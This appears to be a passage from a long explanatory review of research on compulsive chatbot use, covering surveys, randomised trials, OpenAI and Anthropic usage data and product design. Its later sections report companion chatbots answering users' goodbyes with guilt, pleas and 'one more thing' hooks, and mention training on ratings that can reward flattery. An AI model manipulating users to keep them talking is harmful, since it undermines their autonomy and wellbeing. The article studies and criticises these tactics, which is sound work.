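Researchers can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but the questionnaire will then miss more people with the condition. If a higher cut-off had a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 70%, the questionnaire would flag 169 of the 10,000 users, of whom 70 (41%) would have the condition. It would miss 30 people with the condition, compared with 10 before.

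How often a result is right depends on the setting as well as the test. In a clinic where 30% of the patients who come about their chatbot use have the condition, 79% of the people flagged by the original test would have it. In the general population, a negative result would almost always be right, because only 10 of the 8,920 people who tested negative would have the condition. A scale like this could therefore help decide whom a clinician should interview, even though its raw results would be a poor guide to how many people are ill.

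## Whether chatbot use causes the harm

Even a perfect questionnaire can't show whether chatbots make people unhappy if they fill it in only once. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* surveyed medical students and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.34 between AI dependence and stress, depression and anxiety. Depending on AI may have made the students anxious, or they may have come to depend on it because they were already anxious, which is called reverse causation. Something else, such as a demanding exam timetable, may also have caused both.

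The direction of causation matters for diagnosis, because under ICD-11 a person has gaming disorder only if the gaming itself impairs their life. Suppose Tom, the invented student who talks to a chatbot girlfriend until three in the morning, is failing because depression keeps him awake and stops him working, and he uses the chatbot only to pass the time. His chatbot use would then not be causing the impairment, and stopping it would not save his place at university.

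*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, especially among intensive users. The researchers suggested that heavy users may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, but also that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company and use it a lot. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign people to different chatbots.

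### Chinese adolescents in 2022

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. The 3,843 who answered both times were 13 years old on average. This is the study in Vasiliu's review that found the rate of AI dependence rose from 17.1% to 24.2%.

The cut-off behind those rates was low. The adolescents rated five statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), and anyone whose average was above 2 counted as dependent. If 2 and 3 meant "disagree" and "agree", as they usually do, someone who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The answers to individual statements are more informative. About 16% reported losing control of their AI use in the spring and 20% in the autumn, and the share who said it was jeopardising their studies or relationships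 rose from 9% to 14%.

To find out what came first, Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model. Imagine two students who are equally dependent on AI in the spring, one of whom is more depressed. If students like the depressed one tend to be more dependent by the autumn, depression predicts a rise in dependence. The model makes the opposite comparison too, between students who are equally depressed but differ in their dependence. In symbols, with $A$ for AI dependence, $D$ for depression and the numbers 1 and 2 for the two surveys:

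$$A_2 = aA_1 + bD_1 + \text{error}$$

$$D_2 = cD_1 + dA_1 + \text{error}$$

The coefficients $a$ and $c$ measure how stable each problem is. The interesting ones are $b$, which links earlier depression to later dependence, and $d$, which links earlier dependence to later depression.

Huang and colleagues found that $b$ was 0.104. If two students were equally dependent in the spring but one was more depressed by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), that student was about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent by the autumn. The estimate of $d$ was 0.018, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For anxiety, $b$ was 0.078 and $d$ was 0.018.

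This study was large, so its finding of "no effect" is probably not just due to a small sample. The published significance level implies a plausible range for $d$ of about −0.01 to 0.045, and even the upper end is less than half of $b$. On average, dependence on AI therefore had little or no effect on these adolescents' mood half a year later. It could still have seriously harmed a few of them. If AI made 2% of them a full standard deviation more depressed, the group's average depression score would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

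The students' motives fit the view that people use chatbots to cope. Students who were more depressed in the spring were more inclined to use AI for escape or company by the autumn, and those who had these motives in the spring became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not predict dependence. But worsening mental health can't explain why dependence became more common, because average depression and anxiety fell slightly between the two surveys.

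These results are now mostly of historical interest, because few of the adolescents can have talked to anything like a modern companion chatbot. The study counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. The paper's definition of AI also mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese rival, but neither was available in the spring of 2022, so it is unclear exactly what the students had in mind when they answered.

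Two surveys are also too few to separate changes in a person from lasting differences between people. A shy boy may be both more depressed than his classmates and more drawn to chatbots throughout the year. With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with his or her own usual level. Gaming researchers already make this comparison. *Reciprocal Within-Person Dynamics Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Physical Activity, and Loneliness* followed young gamers through three surveys in a year.

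### Adults who use chatbots for company

Longitudinal studies of adolescents are still rare, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. The larger recent studies followed adults.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 people completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions and seeking company.

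When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each seemed to increase the other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. This contradicts Huang and colleagues. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly reduce their connection.

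In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a person's general sense of connection is stable, so chatbots should affect passing feelings of isolation first. That is reasonable, but a bad week can also skew the answer to a single question more easily. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Because the result depends on which of two loneliness measures is used, it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a diagnosis on it.

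Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people more like those in the Reddit accounts. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They conclude that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower wellbeing, mainly because heavy users spend less time with people in person.

Their numbers support a weaker claim. How intensively people used chatbots in the first survey did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, once the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and later use (the coefficient was −0.03, and the true value could easily be zero). The harm appears only indirectly, because early use predicts later use and later use goes with lower wellbeing. But people reported their later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the second link doesn't show which caused which. If a man got divorced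 nine months after the first survey, felt miserable and started talking to a chatbot every night, his misery would count in the researchers' model as an effect of his chatbot use. The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so the same objection applies to that measure.

| Study | Did distress predict later chatbot use or dependence? | Did use or dependence predict later distress? |
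|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, depression and anxiety | Yes | No |
| Folk and Dunn, one question on isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Folk and Dunn, broader social connection | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, wellbeing | Not tested | Not directly |

Distress predicted later chatbot use in every test, but the evidence that use predicts later distress is mixed. These findings don't show that chatbots are harmless to the people most at risk. In the Character.AI study, the most intensive users, whose follow-up answers would be the most useful, were less likely to return for the second survey. A quarter of the people who did return had stopped using Character.AI. Intensive users were more likely to have continued, but using chatbots for companionship made no clear difference to whether people continued.

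The findings differ again for students who use AI mainly for work. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* plausibly suggests that dependence could cause harm because students who hand over their thinking get fewer chances to feel competent. But *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, which used three surveys, linked dependence indirectly to less anxiety, because dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. The researchers don't conclude that dependence is good for anyone. Their scale measured worries such as being replaced by AI, and it may have identified students who were busy with their work.

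### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Randomised trials address reverse causation. If researchers assign people to chatbots at random, each group will have roughly the same number of lonely people, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran it as part of a wider project that also examined OpenAI's usage logs. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was given one of nine combinations of chat mode and task. The mode was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. The task was to talk about anything they liked, to discuss a personal topic set for the day (such as what they were most grateful for), or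 to discuss an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. They defined emotional dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The table gives the results from the March 2025 version. The first three columns compare randomly assigned groups, and the last shows how each outcome was associated with time spent using the chatbot, which participants chose for themselves.

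| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with open choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | No clear difference | +0.03 (not significant) | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

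The differences between the assigned groups are tiny, at most about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They may not be real, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignment itself had changed. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Keen people may be more prone to dependence whatever they use, so comparing people who spent the same time would make text look worse than it is.

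In the abstract of their revised paper, Fang and colleagues report that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", which is the safer reading. Typing rather than speaking made no detectable difference to how lonely or dependent people became, and neither did discussing their feelings rather than the history of technology.

The link with time was more consistent. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. Although the trial was randomised, it did not assign people to long or short conversations, so this is not an experimental result, though news reports can easily make it sound like one. A woman who fell out with her best friend in the second week, for example, might well have talked to ChatGPT more and finished the month lonelier because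 of the falling-out.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than using none. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers noted that holidays or the season could explain that. The trial also tested only light use. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Most had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, participants' average score for problematic use was 1.20, where 1 was the lowest possible.

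### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Theories of addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). Normally the two go together, so someone who tires of a song stops playing it. In an addiction, a person can keep pursuing something they no longer enjoy much. This would help to explain impaired control, since boredom no longer limits the behaviour. It would also help to distinguish an addict from an enthusiast like Maya, the invented translator, who wants to get back to her fantasy story because she enjoys it.

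*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this split in chatbot users. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The team made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. To adjust the warmth like a drug dose, the team used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it.

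They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics and whether the chatbot could remember earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people growing to like the cold ones.

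Signs of attachment went the other way. Every week the researchers asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and used the answers as their main measure of wanting. On average, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder than users of the cold ones. Sadness increased in all the groups over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. At the end, users of the warm versions were also nearly 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

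This is the best experimental evidence so far that a chatbot's personality can increase attachment while its appeal fades. It is less certain that it shows the kind of wanting that matters for addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people also feel sad at the end of a good holiday. Participants used the chatbot on a fixed timetable, so the researchers couldn't see whether anyone would use it in secret or stay up too late with it. To test behaviour, they let participants choose to spend a little time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than users of the cold ones.

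Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their own wanting and liking had gone up or down. They describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as a signal of "dependency formation". But some people would fall into this group even if changes in wanting and liking were unrelated. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would show both by chance. The actual figure was lower because wanting and liking moved together for most people.

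The comparison between versions is more convincing, since chance should affect the warm and cold groups alike. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the split. Among people who also discussed personal matters, there was one more for every 11. The researchers tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance. The one-in-23 result would be borderline on the usual test, which checks for a change in either direction.

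The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on people's mental or social health. Those who talked about personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues say that severe dependency involves harm they did not find, and that displacement, where chatbot use takes time from healthier activities, may better explain their results.

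Other experiments have found that chatbots can comfort people, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that companion apps make people less lonely. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial in which Dunn and others had students talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a random fellow student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to a student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did.

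Relief is not evidence against addiction, since negative reinforcement can sustain an addiction. But a patient who gets relief from a chatbot may lose something useful by giving it up. Dunn also worked on an experiment in which people who practised a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to then have it with the person concerned.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual experiment by taking AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

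Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. That would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, a change few people would notice in themselves. The group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the others.

This is direct evidence that everyday AI use can do some social harm, but the findings fit poorly with addiction. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of the participants, and people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Someone who gets recipes from ChatGPT may call her mother less often without having lost control of her AI use.

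The experiment also gave some indication of whether people suffer without AI. On average, regular users' emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly when they gave it up for two weeks. If withdrawal were common among them, many should have been miserable, at least at the start. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% kept to the ban throughout.

But the study probably missed the people most likely to suffer withdrawal, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Tom, who has never lasted seven days without his chatbot, might well have refused. The ban did not clearly reduce problematic use either. Scores fell in both groups by the follow-up, with no significant difference between them.

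Even the loneliness result is uncertain. The researchers had designed the study to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, and small effects from such studies often shrink when others repeat them. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. Those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, against less than $6 for the others, and 86% of them completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but such adjustments can't fully make up for missing answers.

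Participants were also poor judges of their own habits. In the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

### The people missing from the trials

Tom has used a chatbot for four hours a night for fourteen months. No trial has tested use that heavy and prolonged, and researchers could not ethically assign people to it. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues lasted four weeks, with a few minutes of conversation a day, whereas WHO normally expects gaming disorder to have been evident for a year before it is diagnosed. Both teams used models from 2024, which are much less capable than today's chatbots.

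A rare disorder is also hard to detect in a trial of ordinary volunteers. If 1% of users developed an addiction in a year (an invented figure), we would expect about one new case in a month among Fang's 981 participants, and fewer if five minutes of use a day is too little to cause addiction. To show reliably that one kind of chatbot doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 people in each group for a year.

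Trials would also have to diagnose the people they study, which none of these did. A rise in the average score for emotional dependence could come from a few people with serious problems or from many who had just grown fond of a chatbot.

Zhao's method could be more useful if researchers instead recruited users who have asked for help after repeatedly failing to quit. They could block the chatbot for half of them and give the others the usual care. Several months later, clinicians who did not know which group each person was in could judge how well they were sleeping, studying and working. If those who lost access recovered faster, their chatbot use had probably been causing some of the harm.

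## What company data and product design show

The trials missed the heaviest users, but chatbot companies have records of them. A company can see how often people return, how late they stay and what they type, without relying on users' memories. However, it sees much less of their lives offline, and it decides which results to publish.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, examined its own records alongside the four-week trial it ran with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations automatically, so no researcher had to read them.

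They had a language model answer questions about each conversation. Five broad questions covered signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, possible dependence and problematic use, which here meant potentially compulsive or unhealthy behaviour. If the model answered yes to any of these, it also answered related narrower questions, such as whether the user had expressed affection or ChatGPT had used a pet name.

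The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its top 1,000 users by number of messages sent on at least one day. Power users' conversations contained more emotional signs of every kind, and pet names were more than twice as common. But the two groups gave broadly similar answers in a survey, and only a minority of each thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

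Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. Most of them never or hardly ever showed most of the signs. Only in the top tenth did a given sign turn up regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. So even among people chosen for heavy use, frequent emotional use was unusual. (The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for pet names and the top tenth for problematic use may be different people.)

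This helps explain how trials of ordinary volunteers could find tiny average effects while some Reddit users describe serious trouble. But it doesn't show that the top tenth were addicted, because people can feel affection for a chatbot without losing control of their use. A model given only the text of a conversation can also miss the behaviour that matters. Tom, the invented student, might talk to his chatbot girlfriend until three every morning without mentioning the time. The model could also count a cheerful user as having a problem because they joked about being addicted.

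The researchers also followed power users over three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the emotional signs mostly became less common or stayed about the same, though they increased for a minority. This is evidence, but not strong evidence, against the idea that heavy use usually leads to increasing involvement, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. For example, someone who talked to ChatGPT for six hours after a break-up would probably have less to say about it a month later. Where conversations did grow more emotional, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the user's life was responsible.

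### More than a million people a week

OpenAI later published an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment at around 0.15%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite a count from the same year of more than 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply about 1.2 million people in a single week:

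$$0.0015 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000$$

If only one in ten of them had lost control of their use and come to harm, that would still be 120,000 people, far more than any study of chatbot addiction has examined. A problem that is very rare among users can therefore still deserve health services' attention.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, because OpenAI did not measure addiction. It looked for worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. These patterns overlap with conflict and functional impairment, but the published description doesn't mention failed attempts to stop or a minimum duration. The description also doesn't obviously cover people who use ChatGPT compulsively without being attached to it, such as those who can't stop looking things up.

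OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The system could also miss people who are attached to ChatGPT but don't say so. The estimate covers one week. More people would show signs at some point during a year, but fewer would show them all year.

### Reliance on Claude

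Anthropic's figures come from a study of "disempowerment", in which an AI model distorts or takes over a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, partly for how far users relied on AI. Reliance was moderate if a user had difficulty functioning without AI and became distressed when it was unavailable, and severe if the user could not function without it.

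About 3,850 conversations, or one in 390, showed moderate or severe reliance. Anthropic puts severe reliance alone at one in 2,500 conversations and severe emotional attachment at one in 1,200.

In one group of severe cases, users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching their message limits, and kept coming back compulsively after saying they meant to act on their own. This compulsive return is the closest match to impaired control in either company's data. In roughly a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, users had nobody else to turn to or had rejected the help they had. Most of the others had some human support, but Claude filled gaps in it.

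These descriptions are not fully reliable, because a language model wrote them by summarising many conversations at once, and the researchers noticed that such summaries were not always faithful to the originals. They also compared the model's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since the model could rate a mild case as moderate and still be counted as agreeing.

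Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counted people. Someone who opened 50 chats in that week could appear 50 times, so the two companies' percentages can't show that Claude's users are more dependent than ChatGPT's. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they couldn't see whether anyone's reliance lasted for months or only a few days.

### What outsiders cannot check

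Each company chose its own definition of attachment or dependence, and small changes in a definition can greatly change such low rates. Both have published instructions they gave their models, so other researchers can apply the same questions to other conversations. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the same conversations or try a stricter definition, and privacy is a good reason for this. The companies also stand to gain or lose from the answer, and OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

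Companies could publish more useful figures without releasing any conversations. They could report how many people repeatedly delete their accounts and return within days, or how many chat at three in the morning on most nights for several months. These figures would be better evidence of relapse and lost sleep than the tone of someone's messages. Companies would still need to ask users whether they had been trying to stop, which is feasible, since Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to conversation records for about 400 people.

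### Features that keep people talking

Some researchers place much of the blame on the product. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, describes an earlier paper by Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, who inspected eight popular chatbots, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. They identified four features that might encourage addiction:

- Unpredictable replies: this is the small gamble that Vasiliu's review also mentions. Shen and Yoon compare it to a slot machine, because uncertain rewards tend to release more dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation.
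- Immediate, animated text: five of the eight chatbots displayed their replies word by word, and two made them fade in. Like a slot machine's graphics, the movement may signal that a reward is coming.
- Notifications: Character.AI's characters can start a conversation, and the service emails the user about it. The user may feel that the character cares.
- Empathetic and agreeable replies: a chatbot that agrees with users and makes them feel understood gives them a reason to come back.

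The argument is plausible, but it relies on earlier research into the brain and into other products. Inspecting an interface can't show how it affects people. The animated text is the weakest example, since it also lets people start reading sooner.

In the later Reddit study, Shen and colleagues found 13 entries in which users attached to a companion mentioned its agreeableness. One of them, who had low self-esteem, got hooked on its endless compliments. Six roleplay entries involved several chats running at once, often with different versions of the same character, so users could always start another branch of the story. Customisation can also make a chatbot seem more human. One user built a copy of a celebrity crush that imitated his way of speaking, and found it especially hard to cope with once it also had his voice.

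Memory could make a chatbot harder to leave, because a new one would know nothing about the user. But product design can't be the only reason, since some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study wrote their own "memory files" to preserve a romantic partner's identity from one chat to the next.

Chatbots may be agreeable partly because companies train them on people's ratings of replies, which can reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training on such ratings might therefore produce replies that please people at first but later harm them. However, when the researchers tested a model that scores replies for this kind of training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

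*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, examines chatbots for "dark patterns". These are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine people's autonomy or wellbeing. 404 Media reports that the study lists 37 of them. Designers can use such a list to see what to avoid, but it doesn't measure how many users have been harmed.

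### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

A chatbot will usually keep replying as long as the user keeps typing, whereas a film ends and a friend goes to bed. Users therefore have to decide when to stop, and some products make that harder.

Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose everything, including their characters, chats, likes, posts and "the love that we shared", according to the message quoted by Shen and colleagues. Most of this is an ordinary warning about lost data, but the mention of love is an emotional appeal. The message was a standard pop-up, not text generated by a chatbot, so somebody at the company presumably approved the wording.

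UBC used the message to illustrate how design contributes to addiction, and Yoon accused some companies of deliberately keeping users online regardless of their health or safety. The message is reasonable evidence that one company tried to keep people from leaving. It doesn't show what the company knew about users' health, and we can't determine from Reddit posts how many people changed their minds after reading it.

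De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a more common kind of exit, leaving a conversation. People often signal that they are about to leave by saying goodbye to the chatbot instead of just closing the app. In three sets of real chats, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

To see how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, pose as the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

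| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, or 31% if Flourish, a wellbeing app, is included. A language model sent the 1,200 goodbyes after very short conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real". People who have talked to the same companion for a year may get different replies.

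It's also unclear how far the companies intended this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters, and some characters are supposed to be possessive. One person in the UBC study fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF", which the service had recommended. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the replies result from training, developers' instructions or something else. But Flourish's score suggests that companies can avoid such replies.

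### Curiosity, anger and good manners

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by asking 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

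| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Extra seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea not to leave, because Jessie needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "One more thing" to say before the user goes | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
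| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's claim that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages people sent after Jessie said there was one more thing. The same reply extended the conversation by less than a minute and a half.

People didn't stay because they expected to enjoy it. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say were no more likely to think that continuing would be fun. They were more curious, at 68 points out of 100 against about 51 for the others. In the first experiment, the statistical analysis also linked anger to extra messages, though not to extra time, probably because people stopped just long enough to tell Jessie off. (The researchers had randomised Jessie's replies and not people's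 feelings, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the effect itself.)

Politeness seems to have mattered too. The researchers sorted 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 43% the person answered courteously, and in 75% they repeated that they wanted to go. When Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant suggested talking again after eight that evening.

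### Staying longer and losing control

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics produce results similar to those of addiction, because people stay longer than they intended without enjoying it more. The argument has some merit, since trouble with stopping is a form of impaired control, and an appeal at the moment of departure makes stopping harder. Tom may have promised himself to log off at midnight, but if his chatbot girlfriend has one more thing to tell him every night, the app makes it even harder to keep a promise he already struggles to keep.

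But the participants in the experiments weren't addicted to Jessie. They had just started using the chatbot, the researchers had told them to say goodbye, and most of those who answered were trying to leave. Television cliffhangers also keep people up later than they planned. Staying an extra 80 seconds out of curiosity is too common to count as a symptom.

The design of slot machines encourages people to keep playing and may well contribute to gambling disorder, but most players don't have the disorder. Companion apps likewise seem unlikely to addict most of the people who try them. De Freitas and colleagues report that sessions are long but that users leave for good at a high rate. Judging by the last column of the table, some of the tactics may even drive people away.

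It is not yet known whether these tactics cause addiction in a minority of users. Researchers could find out by switching off the manipulative goodbyes for a random group of an app's users, then counting how many people in each group tried to quit over the following year and failed. Companies could easily run that experiment. People can object to the tactics without waiting for the result, because misleading or pressuring customers can be wrong even if none of them becomes ill.

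### Break reminders and better replies

Companies say they are trying to reduce dependence. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT now suggested taking a break during long sessions, but it gave no figures on how many users did. A reminder might well help someone who has lost track of time, but it seems less likely to help someone who knows how late it is and can't stop.

OpenAI, advised by clinicians, had trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, for example, ChatGPT should respond warmly but explain that it can't replace the people in their life. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance had dropped by about 80% in recent use. It also reported that, on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the new model met the standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version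 from two months earlier.

Independent clinicians also saw an improvement, though a smaller one. They judged that the newer model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance than GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good only 71% to 77% of the time.

These figures measure what ChatGPT writes, so they don't show that users became less dependent. A person can read a suggestion to ring a friend and carry on typing. Someone deeply attached to ChatGPT might also move to a companion app that sends messages pleading with them to stay. To show a benefit, OpenAI would have to follow the same people before and after the change and examine their lives as well as their chats.

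Long conversations, where dependent users are likely to spend their time, are particularly hard to safeguard. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards for such conversations needed strengthening. In 2026 it described new ways to recognise risks that become clear only over time, but these covered self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop across many of them.

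Shen told UBC that the companies' recent measures were a step in the right direction but not enough, given other design features and personal factors such as loneliness. In their earlier paper, she and Yoon recommended making notifications easy to turn off, a simple change that is hard to object to. They also favoured reminders that a chatbot isn't human, which Shen said some users don't realise. But one person in Shen and colleagues' Reddit study already knew the chatbot wasn't real, sometimes cried over the time spent on something imaginary, and was too used to it to stop.

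## What clinicians have seen and tried

Clinicians have published very few examinations of people who can't stop using a chatbot. A psychiatrist could examine such a person far more thoroughly than a researcher could by reading posts or chat logs. Most clinical writing about chatbots concerns delusions, and clinicians mention addiction mainly as a worry.

Many clinicians share that worry. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, most feared that AI could harm their patients, with dependence among the possible harms, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. But clinicians can worry about dependence without having treated it, and when they do count patients, they usually count those with other problems. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions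 a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who saw seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI.

Some case collections also contain fewer cases than they appear to. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, "Case 21" is an expert commentary and "Case 22" is a review of other research.

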